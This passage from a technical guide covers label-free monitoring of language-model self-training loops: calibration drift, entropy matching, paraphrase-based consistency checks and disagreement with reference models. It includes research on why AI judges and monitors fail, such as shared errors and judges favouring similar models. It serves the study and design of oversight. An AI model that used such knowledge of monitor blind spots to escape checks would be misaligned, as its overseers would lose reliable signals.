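Over four rounds, entropy fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats in the standard loop. With one pass and exact sampling, it went from 0.292 to 0.296. The second result comes from a single seed, but it fits the theory well. Because a single pass also means less training, a control run made two passes over half of the answers, which takes the same number of steps. It kept only 88.1% of the entropy per round, so repetition itself causes some of the loss.

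The model in the run with flat entropy still ended up underconfident, with mean confidence on the multiple-choice questions 7.3 points below accuracy. A team that sees steady entropy in its training answers therefore can't assume that confidence is steady elsewhere.

The argument also requires training on every sampled answer, but most self-training loops train on only a selected subset. In a test with one seed, Sumit and colleagues kept only the more confident half of each round's answers. Mean confidence ended 4.6 points above accuracy, but 0.3 points below it when they kept a random half. Selection by majority vote should have a similar bias.

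### Recalibrating without labels

The label-free correction in this experiment was *entropy matching*, which sets each round's temperature so that average entropy on a fixed set of questions matches that of the calibrated starting model. Sumit and colleagues adapted the idea from *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which aligns a post-trained model's probabilities with those of its pretrained version.

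In the standard loop, expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.0 points with either the original temperature or the matched one, and 8.9 with a temperature refitted on labels. Matching reduced error more in variants that had drifted further. A training loss that gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently left the model 13.2 points underconfident. Matching cut its ECE from 14.7 to 9.4 points, close to the 9.1 achieved with labels. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on reference answers, matching cut ECE from 24.7 to 5.7 points.

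In all the small model's three-seed comparisons, accuracy stayed within about one point of its starting value. This matters because entropy matching restores calibration only if accuracy hasn't changed. For example, if a calibrated model answers yes-or-no questions with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, and training raises its confidence to 90%, entropy matching returns its confidence to 60% whatever has happened to its accuracy.

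| Accuracy after training | Confidence minus accuracy, before matching | Confidence minus accuracy, after matching |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | −30 points |
| 60% | +30 points | 0 |
| 30% | +60 points | +30 points |

In the first row, the model's increase in confidence is justified, but matching removes it. The matching temperature is 5.4 in all three cases, so it doesn't indicate whether the increase is justified or inflated.

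Luo and colleagues derived a general version of this limit. Even if a model's confidence matches a perfectly calibrated reference model's, the remaining calibration error depends on their difference in accuracy and comes entirely from questions they answer differently. Their method therefore uses only questions on which the models agree. It reduced the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct across 57 subjects from 23.7 to 8.6 points, slightly better than the 9.7 from fitting temperatures on small labelled sets. But the method improves calibration by leaving out the changed answers, which matter most for detecting a decline.

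Unlabelled data can sometimes prove that a model is miscalibrated, if one can assume another model is calibrated. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that label-free correction can guarantee an improvement exactly when the two models' predictions can't both be calibrated. In its example, a calibrated reference always gives an investment a 50% chance of doubling, while a stronger model gives it 10% half of the time and 70% the other half. The stronger model's predictions average 40% rather than 50%, so it must be miscalibrated.

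Similar reasoning works for checkpoints, because accuracy can't rise by more than the share of questions whose answers changed. If mean confidence rises by 5 points from a calibrated start and only 2% of answers changed, at least 3 points of the rise are overconfidence. If 20% changed, accuracy could have risen by the full 5 points or fallen by as much as 20.

### When accuracy and confidence both rise

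In reinforcement learning with true rewards, accuracy often improves as confidence grows. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with group relative policy optimization, the algorithm in the first section's example, mean token-based confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
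|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE | 31.1 points | 24.8 points |
| Average gap where confidence exceeds accuracy | 31.2 points | 36.2 points |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

ECE fell because accuracy had risen, so the drop does not show that calibration improved. Where the model was already overconfident, it became more so, and its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its stated confidence was even less informative, with an AUROC that fell from 0.609 to 0.532, barely above chance.

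Discrimination doesn't always get worse. Xie and colleagues used the same algorithm on Qwen3-4B and averaged the results over seven tasks. ECE fell from 16.3 to 13.5 points as accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.6%, while AUROC stayed at about 0.81. They too attribute the lower ECE to the gain in accuracy.

Ma and colleagues argue that the reward leads to overconfidence because the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct solution. But any mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward, so the reward allows this narrowing without requiring it. The training algorithm also affects calibration. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to forecast chance events and found that group relative policy optimization made them highly overconfident, while two other algorithms with the same reward left them well calibrated. It traced the difference to dividing rewards by their standard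 deviation, which many majority-vote loops also do.

The size of a rise in confidence is also a poor guide to how much a model has learned. Zhang, Peng and colleagues compared two methods in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, such as a correct solution. On science questions, one method raised Qwen3-8B's mean confidence from 90% to 97% and its accuracy from 31% to 49%. The other raised confidence only to 94%, but accuracy to 81%. Accuracy can also fall as confidence rises. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that this kind of training consistently made answers more confident, with fewer expressions of doubt. In earlier work on science and programming, accuracy rose as these expressions disappeared, but in the paper's own mathematics experiments performance fell.

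Better discrimination doesn't rule out a decline either. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) trained a vision-language model on its own majority answers to questions about charts. On types of chart the model hadn't trained on, accuracy fell by 8 to 19 points across five runs. The AUROC of its agreement across redrawn versions of the same chart rose in every run.

Confidence can become less reliable even without further training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two small Llama-based models repeatedly criticise and revise their answers to MMLU questions, using only prompting in most experiments. Calibration error tended to rise over the rounds, and by the fifth round the most confident answers were less accurate than at the start, as in the trivia loop. It is less clear when to recalibrate. The paper's abstract favours doing so after every round, but a single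 recalibration at the end gave the lowest error in the experiments.

### What a team can track and what it has to audit

After calibrating the starting model once with labels, a team can track drift in mean confidence without more labels. It should keep the starting temperature and store log-probabilities at full precision. In Sumit and colleagues' starting model, 283 of 600 answers had a confidence of at least 0.999999, so rounding would have created many ties. As with entropy, the questions and settings have to stay the same. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that longer, more deliberate reasoning improves calibration, so a new length limit, for example, could change the results.

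Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy requires a fresh audit. At 57% accuracy, 400 labels give a margin of error of about ±5 points, as large as the whole drift in the trivia loop. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% probability would take roughly 600 labels. A large enough audit can also supply labels for refitting the temperature without assuming that accuracy hasn't changed.

The most confident answers need a separate sample, since an audit of 250 random questions includes only about 50 from the top fifth by confidence. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 86.7% to 80.0% within that group would take about 380 judgments per checkpoint. This extra judging is easiest to justify when users or a filter accept confident answers without review, because nobody else is likely to catch those errors.

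## Consistency checks on transformed questions

A consistency check compares a model's answers to two related questions, whereas a confidence measure describes how it answers a single question. If a model estimates that a recipe needs 300 grams of flour for four people and 500 grams for eight, its answers violate a metamorphic relation, because doubling the portions should double the flour. A team can count such violations without ground-truth labels.

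### Origins in software testing

Software testers developed the method for programs whose output they couldn't check. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is large, it's hard to confirm that a route of length 34 is really the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from *a* to *c* must equal the shortest distance from *c* to *a*. If the program returns two different distances, it has a bug.

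Chen and colleagues designed their tests around mistakes that programmers often make. In one example, a program searches a sorted list by repeatedly halving it, but skips an entry whenever it moves to the upper half. It correctly finds 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, but searching for the neighbouring entries, 18 and 40, exposes the bug.

### Relations for language models

The table gives one example of each common type of relation.

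| Change | Example | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "How many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5?" becomes "How many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are multiples of 3, 5 or both?" | Same answer |
| Reordered options | "A: 46, B: 52" becomes "A: 52, B: 46" | Same number, different letter |
| Renamed variables | "Solve *x* + 3 = 10" becomes "Solve *t* + 3 = 10" | Same value |
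| Negation | "Will it rain in Oslo tomorrow?" becomes "Will Oslo stay dry tomorrow?" | Probabilities sum to 1 |
| Scaled quantity | Flour for four people becomes flour for eight | Twice the amount |
| Translation there and back | A question goes from English to German and back | Same answer |
| Monotonic change | The predicted 100-metre world record for 2032 becomes the one for 2036 | The later time is no slower |

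*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers. A relation that works for one task may fail for another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings shouldn't change the answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may reasonably raise its sentiment score. A test can also transform the model's answer. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) rewrites an answer with synonyms or antonyms. If the answer was right, the synonym version should still count as true and the antonym version shouldn't.

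Most of the relations in the catalogue require the answer to stay the same, so a self-trained model that gives one answer to everything would satisfy all of them. In an example from *Co-rewarding*, a model trained by majority vote correctly worked out that a sum was 142 and then gave 0 as its final answer. A model that always answers 0 would pass every paraphrase test, and even a scaling test, because twice 0 is 0. Asking for the sum plus 5 would expose it, so a set of checks should include some relations that force the answer to change.

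### Asking the same question again

Several popular error detectors ask a model exactly the same question multiple times and compare its answers. *Self-consistency* methods measure how much the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* groups free-text answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one answer, and then calculates the entropy of the groups. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that resampling works for arbitrary errors, which vary between samples, but misses errors that the model repeats reliably.

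Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 samples per question from four models and called an error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied across samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent, where 0.5 is chance. Larger models made far fewer varied errors but about as many self-consistent ones. Sharpening turns varied errors into self-consistent ones, so resampling should become less useful as a loop proceeds.

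Transforming a question can reveal that a model has become confident in two incompatible answers, which resampling the same wording can't. Suppose a model gives only two answers to a counting question, 46 and 52, and its favourite has a probability of 60%. One sample from each of two wordings will disagree 48% of the time if the wordings favour the same answer, and 52% of the time if they favour different ones. If sharpening then raises the favourite to 95% on both wordings, disagreement falls to 9.5% in the first case and rises to 90.5% in the second. In both cases, 95% of the samples from each wording give that wording's favourite answer, so resampling can't distinguish them.

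The fall from 48% to 9.5% is less informative. It would be the same whether the shared favourite was 46 or 52.

### One check from design to reading

Suppose a team wants to test a loop with 500 short-answer mathematics questions held out of training. Another model paraphrases each question. The team then has to confirm that each paraphrase has the same answer as the original.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a suitable procedure for filtering paraphrases in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, because these would test very little. One model then judged whether both versions asked for exactly the same information, and another checked that each version implied the other. When people reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs, they judged the two questions equivalent in 92% to 98% of cases, depending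 on the dataset.

Next, the starting and current checkpoints answer both versions of every question under the same settings. To reduce noise, the team takes the most common of eight answers to each version. A pair is a violation if a checkpoint's answers to the two versions differ.

| | Current checkpoint consistent | Current checkpoint inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting checkpoint consistent** | 395 | 45 |
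| **Starting checkpoint inconsistent** | 20 | 40 |

Violations rose from 60 to 85. People then read the 105 pairs on which at least one checkpoint was inconsistent and remove any faulty paraphrases. They only have to decide whether two questions ask the same thing, which is usually much easier than solving them. Suppose they find 22 faulty pairs, all among the 40 that both checkpoints violated. Faulty pairs tend to fall in this group because a competent model will give different answers every time if the two versions have different correct answers. After these pairs are removed, the violation rate still rises between checkpoints, from 38 in 478 (7.9%) to 63 in 478 (13.2%).

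The removal doesn't affect the paired test, which uses only the pairs that changed. Of those, 45 became inconsistent and 20 became consistent. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided towards inconsistency would happen about once in 1,000 tries, so the model has almost certainly become less consistent.

The model may not have become less accurate. If it used to get both versions of a question wrong and now gets one right, the improvement appears as a new violation. The minimum error rate implied by the contradictions has risen from about 4% to 6.6%, but the true error rate could have moved either way. Labelling the 45 newly inconsistent pairs would show on how many of them the model got worse. Measuring overall accuracy would also require labelling a sample of the consistent pairs.

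The team also needs to control for randomness by asking each original question twice without changing it. Fluri and colleagues did this for paraphrased forecasting questions and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large violations. In a self-training loop, each checkpoint needs its own control, because sharpening makes answers less random. If violations and the disagreement between answers to identical questions both fall by 6 points, the model may be no better at recognising that two wordings mean the same thing.

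Keeping only the violations that recur, in order to remove noise, can favour faulty tests. Cho and colleagues reran about 99,000 violations nine times. Of those that reviewers had judged to be real errors, 21% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of those caused by a faulty transformation.

### How often violations point to errors

Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on three older models, including GPT-4. The models violated the relation in 18% of tests. Reviewers examined more than 900 violations and judged 62% to be real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software behind these tests, reports false-positive rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

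Bad transformations were the most common cause of false alarms. In one test, a step meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made the question about Chile's capital hard to understand. Other false alarms arose when the software compared answers. When models were asked about the relation between Charles I and Charles II, it treated "son" and "successor" as a contradiction, although both were acceptable. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) concludes that the ambiguity of language makes false alarms hard to avoid.

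Because the questions came from labelled datasets, Cho and colleagues could compare violations with true errors.

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Relation held** | 53% of tests | 27% |
| **Relation violated** | 11% | 10% |

The tests flagged 27% of wrong answers and 17% of right ones, so a violation is only weak evidence that the original answer was wrong. One reason is that the mistake may be in the answer to the transformed question, which this comparison doesn't check. Most wrong answers passed, probably because the model made a similar mistake on both versions.

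A violation also reveals little about its cause. *From Untestable to Testable* points out that a failed test of ordinary software leads to a particular piece of code, while the fault in a language model may lie anywhere in billions of parameters. Running the same pairs on each saved checkpoint helps a little, because it shows in which round a violation first appeared and therefore which training data to examine.

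Consistency checks can reveal changes that average accuracy hides. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% with the original wording and 52.7% by majority verdict across all wordings, but the two verdicts differed on 16.5% of the questions. Each verdict was right or wrong according to an answer key, so two different wrong answers counted as a match. A check without labels would compare the answers themselves and count those pairs as violations too.

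Some of the apparent inconsistency may come from faulty paraphrases. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, all 13 models averaged 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions. The models may have seen the originals in training, but a small share of faulty paraphrases would also lower the scores of strong and weak models by similar amounts, and the human review does not rule out a few per cent being faulty.

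### Consistency as a stand-in for accuracy

Fluri and colleagues developed their checks for tasks where nobody can verify the answers in time, including evaluating chess positions that machines judge better than people. Rotating a chess board that has no pawns and no possibility of castling can't change who is winning, as any amateur can verify. Yet Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, sometimes evaluated the same position very differently after a rotation. In another test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it denied bail but would have granted it to someone with a worse criminal record.

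*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tests whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. It measures accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. It measures inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model's contradictory forecasts.

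The result depended heavily on the relation, and the best one used conditional probabilities. If a model gives event A a 40% chance, and B a 50% chance if A happens, it should give a 20% chance to both happening. Across forecasters, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate.

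Even the high correlations may not carry over to a self-training loop. They come from comparing different models, and Paleka and colleagues note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Successive checkpoints of one model differ mainly in how long they have trained on their own answers, and that training can make a model more consistent without making it more capable.

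### When every version gets the same wrong answer

A model that counts the overlap twice will answer 52 to every paraphrase of the question about multiples of 3 or 5. It may also pass a check that the number of positive integers below 100 divisible by 3 or 5 and the number divisible by neither sum to 99. If the model calculates the second number by subtracting 52 from 99, it gets 47 instead of 53, and the two wrong answers still sum to 99.

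A relation aimed at this mistake does expose it. Every multiple of 6 is also a multiple of 3, so the number of integers divisible by 3 or 6 equals the number divisible by 3, which is 33. A model that counts the overlap twice gets 33 + 16 = 49. Chen and colleagues took this approach with the search program, and it has the same limitation here, since someone has to suspect the mistake first.

Some mistakes go undetected whichever relation is checked. The model in the invoice example can misread an ambiguous date as April in every paraphrase and translation without contradicting itself.

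Having a model check its own work has a similar weakness. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* asked models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether it had that property. A model that misunderstands the concept can pass by making the same mistake in both steps. This may help explain why the more consistent models in the paper's medical case study reproduced more of the errors that clinicians had confirmed.

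### When the loop trains on the check

Some methods now reward consistency across wordings. In the first version of *Co-rewarding*, a separate model rephrases each training question, and the model being trained answers each version eight times. The majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other, so a wrong answer that depends on one wording is less likely to earn a reward.

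This can make training more stable. On 7,500 questions from the MATH dataset, the method kept improving while ordinary majority voting collapsed. Part of the benefit came from exchanging labels. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 81.2% on MATH-500 with the exchange and 80.2% with ordinary majority voting on the same original and rephrased questions, although a one-point difference on 500 questions could be noise. But the method also collapsed on another set of about 14,000 problems.

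A team that uses this reward can no longer treat paraphrase consistency as an independent warning signal, because it has become one of the loop's internal metrics, like the agreement rate. A paraphrase test on new questions can still show whether the trained consistency generalises, but a good result is no longer evidence of accuracy.

Even without training, making forecasts more consistent may not make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted its forecasts to remove the contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the relations used for the adjustment, but neither their accuracy nor their consistency on other relations reliably improved. A forecaster could also pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to every question.

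### Hidden and newly invented relations

One reply is that a team can train on some relations and keep others hidden for testing. Some evidence supports this. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, large violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities. The increases may be noise, but the improvement didn't extend to these two relations. Testing on a hidden relation can therefore reveal contradictions that remain after a model has learned to satisfy the trained ones. For the same reason, passing a test on one hidden relation is only weak evidence that the model would satisfy the others.

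A relation invented halfway through a run has no earlier results for comparison, but the team can get a baseline by testing it on the saved starting checkpoint. Paleka and colleagues suggest training an adversary to find checks that the model will fail. In one comparison in chess, Fluri and colleagues used a search that gradually modified positions to make Leela's evaluations more inconsistent, and it found the most severe contradictions about nine times as often as they occurred in random positions. But the violation rate depends on the size of the search, so the team has to use the same size for every checkpoint.

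Hidden relations, like audit sets, become less reliable if a team keeps using them to choose checkpoints. This happens more slowly than if the team trained on them, but after enough rounds the team would need a new relation and people to confirm that its transformations preserve the answer.

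## Disagreement with independent models

A consistency check compares a model's answers with each other, so it misses any mistake the model repeats in every version of a question. A model from outside the loop may not make that mistake. If a checkpoint answers 52 to the counting question and the outside model answers 46, at least one of them is wrong. If such disagreements become more common from round to round, someone should look at them.

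A *reference model* is a model that took no part in the loop and stays fixed while a team compares checkpoints with it. The comparison needs no labels, but disagreement can grow because the checkpoint has improved, and it can shrink while the checkpoint gets worse.

### What a change in agreement shows

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a later checkpoint gets 50 wrong that an earlier one got right, with no other changes. Each new error creates a disagreement if the reference model answers that question correctly, and removes one if the reference model is also wrong, because the two models then give the same answer. Agreement therefore falls by 3 percentage points if the reference model is right on 40 of the 50, stays the same if it is right on 25, and rises by 2 points if it is right on 15.

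The last two cases are plausible in a self-training loop. The model is most likely to stop answering a question correctly if its answers to that question varied at the start, and other models may well find those questions hard too. The check is more sensitive on questions with many possible answers, because two models that are both wrong can still give different answers, but it misses the error if both make the same mistake.

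The easiest model to compare with is a frozen copy of the starting model, but disagreement with it measures how much the model has changed, not whether it has got worse. A checkpoint whose accuracy improves from 60% to 75% must disagree with the starting model on at least 15% of questions. The comparison can also miss errors that were there from the start. In the earlier example of 100 questions, sharpening never changes the most common answer to each question. Comparing the two models' most common answers would then show no disagreement, even as the loop reinforces the 40 wrong ones.

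### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With three models, agreement rates alone can give an estimate of accuracy if the models' errors are independent. On yes-or-no questions, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂, they agree on a share

*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

of the questions. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a simpler quantity, *u*₁₂ = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1). The other two pairs give *u*₁₃ and *u*₂₃ in the same way. Multiplying *u*₁₂ by *u*₁₃ and dividing by *u*₂₃ cancels the accuracies of models 2 and 3, which leaves

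(2*a*₁ − 1)² = *u*₁₂*u*₁₃/*u*₂₃.

If each pair agrees on 68% of questions, as in the earlier example of models with 80% accuracy, each *u* is 0.36. The formula gives (2*a*₁ − 1)² = 0.36, so *a*₁ = 80%, as long as the models are better than chance.

Suppose the models are still 80% accurate but share enough errors to agree on 80% of questions. Each *u* is then 0.6, and the formula gives an accuracy of about 89% because it counts agreement beyond the 68% expected from independent models as evidence of accuracy.

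The idea is much older than language models. Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated the error rates of clinicians who had assessed the same patients, without knowing the true answers. Their method starts with estimated answers, uses them to estimate each clinician's reliability, re-estimates the answers with more weight on the reliable clinicians, and repeats until the estimates settle. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, worked directly from agreement rates, and their estimates on two real datasets were within a few per cent of the true accuracy. They also relaxed the requirement of independent errors, but had to replace it with other assumptions.

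### Disagreement between training runs

A related method needs only one training recipe. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds and counted how often each pair disagreed on new, unlabelled images. The disagreement rate could have been anything from zero, if both networks made identical errors, to twice the error rate, if they never erred on the same image. It was close to the error rate. For most pairs that differed only in their seeds, the error rate was between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

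Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate equals the error rate on average if the predictions of many such runs, taken together, are well calibrated. Suppose that 70% of runs label a certain kind of image a cat and 30% a dog, and that such images are cats 70% of the time. A randomly chosen run is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, so its error rate is 42%. Two runs agree with the same probability, so they also disagree 42% of the time.

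Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular because checking the calibration condition on new data requires the labels that the method was supposed to replace. They also found that calibration got worse as the runs disagreed more, which is when an estimate matters most. Their simpler proof shows that the disagreement rate is the error rate predicted by the runs' combined confidence, so it has the same weaknesses in a self-training loop as other confidence measures.

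Sharpening badly violates the condition. If two separate runs followed the table for the 100 questions, after five rounds a sample from each would disagree on only about 6% of questions, even though each model would be wrong on 40%.

Baek and colleagues extended the idea to new kinds of data in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022). When they plotted many networks' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often fell on a line, and the agreement rates between pairs of networks fell on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so the line can be estimated without them. Suppose that pairs of networks that agree on 90% of familiar images agree on 75% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 80% of familiar images agree on 60% of new ones. A network with 85% accuracy on familiar images should then have about 67.5% on new ones. The method beat earlier ones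 in their tests, though they don't claim that the pattern is universal. It was designed for fixed networks tested on new data. In a self-training loop, the model itself changes and its training rewards agreement, so there is little reason to expect the checkpoints to stay on the line.

### How many errors models share

Both approaches would work better with models that fail independently, but language models' errors are mostly *correlated*, meaning that the models share errors more often than they would by chance.

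Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. For 71 models on four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. For 349 mostly open models on harder questions, it was 42%, against 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

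Comparing a checkpoint with a reference model doesn't reveal errors where both give the same wrong answer. Suppose the checkpoint is wrong on 200 of 1,000 four-option questions, and the reference model is also wrong on 100 of those 200. If the models choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, they agree on 60 wrong answers, so 30% of the checkpoint's errors produce no disagreement.

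Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity with a score called CAPA, which compares two models' agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models with 80% accuracy on four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them. If the models actually agree on 75%, the score is about 0.28. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each option, not only their final choices. Calculating the score requires labels, because the expected agreement depends on how accurate the models are.

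Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. All nine judges they tested showed this bias when marking free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Excluding a model from judging its own answers is therefore not enough to make the judging independent.

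Adding more reference models helps less than one might hope. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) use a standard formula for the number of independent forecasters that *N* correlated ones are worth:

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two forecasters. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, choosing between a true and a false answer, had a correlation of 0.70, so they were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies were worth no more, since the formula can't exceed 1/ρ. Between four different model families the correlation was 0.40, at which ten models are worth about 2.2. A correlation of 0.40 is also enough to make the three-model formula report 89% for models that are 80% accurate.

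Preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kind of answer people prefer, seems to be one cause. It raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter version.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports even higher correlations between models from different companies. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures are weaker evidence of shared mistakes than they seem, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome (1 or 0) is the same for all three models. Two people who independently picked random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have an error correlation of about 0.86 on questions that resolve "yes" half of the time. A better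 sign of shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

### Shared errors or shared difficulty

Two models can also agree because some questions are easy and others are hard for all models. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two question sets that Kim and colleagues had used, with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlations shrank, and some became slightly negative.

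That doesn't show that the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess correlation when they included only OpenAI models, because their analysis classed any question that those models all got wrong as hard. The correlation appeared only as they added other companies' models. Similar models can therefore look independent when difficulty is estimated from their answers alone, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

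This matters a great deal for explaining why models agree, but less for estimating accuracy from agreement, because shared difficulty distorts the estimate too. Suppose half of a set of yes-or-no questions are so easy that every model gets them right, and on the other half each model is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Overall accuracy is 80%. Two models agree on all of the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, which is 76% overall, and the three-model formula therefore estimates accuracy at 86%. Estimating accuracy separately for easy and hard questions would fix this, but it requires sorting the questions correctly first.

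### Judges out of their depth

Even a fully independent reference model is of little use if it can't do the task. If it is right on 60% of the yes-or-no questions that a checkpoint has stopped answering correctly, agreement between the two models falls by only a fifth as much as the checkpoint's accuracy. A 10-point fall in accuracy, for example, lowers agreement by 2 points.

Some current models do about as well as guessing when they judge research ideas. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked 19 models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Each model's margin of error is about 10 points, and nearly all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing.

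The models shared some failure patterns. Researchers and models had the same instructions not to focus on how well each proposal answered its motivating question, but the models often based their choice on this anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on pairs of proposals that shared a question, although there were only 18 such pairs. Judges with a common bias like this could agree with each other and all be wrong.

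Getting consistent human labels also took work. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their differences in pairs and kept only strongly held judgments. It reached 77% once the benchmark was limited to pairs with a clear gap in scores. For work of this kind, a team may have no reference, human or machine, that is easy to obtain.

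A weak judge may also rarely disagree. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B accepted every research proposal that experts had rated as sound, but caught only 5.4% of those they had rated as unsound. A more aggressive prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. A team that changed its judge's prompt mid-run could therefore see a large jump in disagreement that the loop did not cause.

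### Choosing a reference model

The reference model should come from a different developer and a different line of models, with training data that overlaps as little as possible. Models with different names can still make nearly identical mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. It is safer to count how often the candidate reference model and the starting model make the same mistake on a labelled set before the loop starts.

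More accurate models tend to be less independent in their errors. On the four-option questions, the rate of identical errors was about 2 points higher when both models came from the same company, and about 5 points higher for each standard deviation of added accuracy in either model. A weaker model with different errors can catch mistakes that a stronger one shares with the monitored model, but it will also raise more false alarms. If the budget allows two reference models, it makes sense to use one strong model and one weaker model with different errors.

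The reference model must also have had no influence on the training. That rules out any model that wrote solutions for the loop, filtered its data, or voted on its pseudo-labels. In *Wisdom of the Crowd*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models from different developers on answers chosen by the group's vote, which gave more weight to models whose own samples agreed with each other. All four models improved, and the vote's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 50.9%. Their theoretical argument assumes that models from different vendors have independent biases, but the findings on shared errors make this doubtful. Training all four on the same labels would also tend to reduce any independence they had at the start. Agreement among the four then becomes one of the loop's own metrics, so a team would need a fifth model as an outside check.

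Hosted models can change without notice, so the team should use a fixed version of the reference model, preferably one it can run itself, and keep the prompt and settings the same. If the questions change between rounds, a second reference model is useful as a control. If all three models start to disagree more with one another, the questions have probably become harder or less clear. If the two reference models agree as often as before but the checkpoint disagrees with them more, training is the more likely cause.

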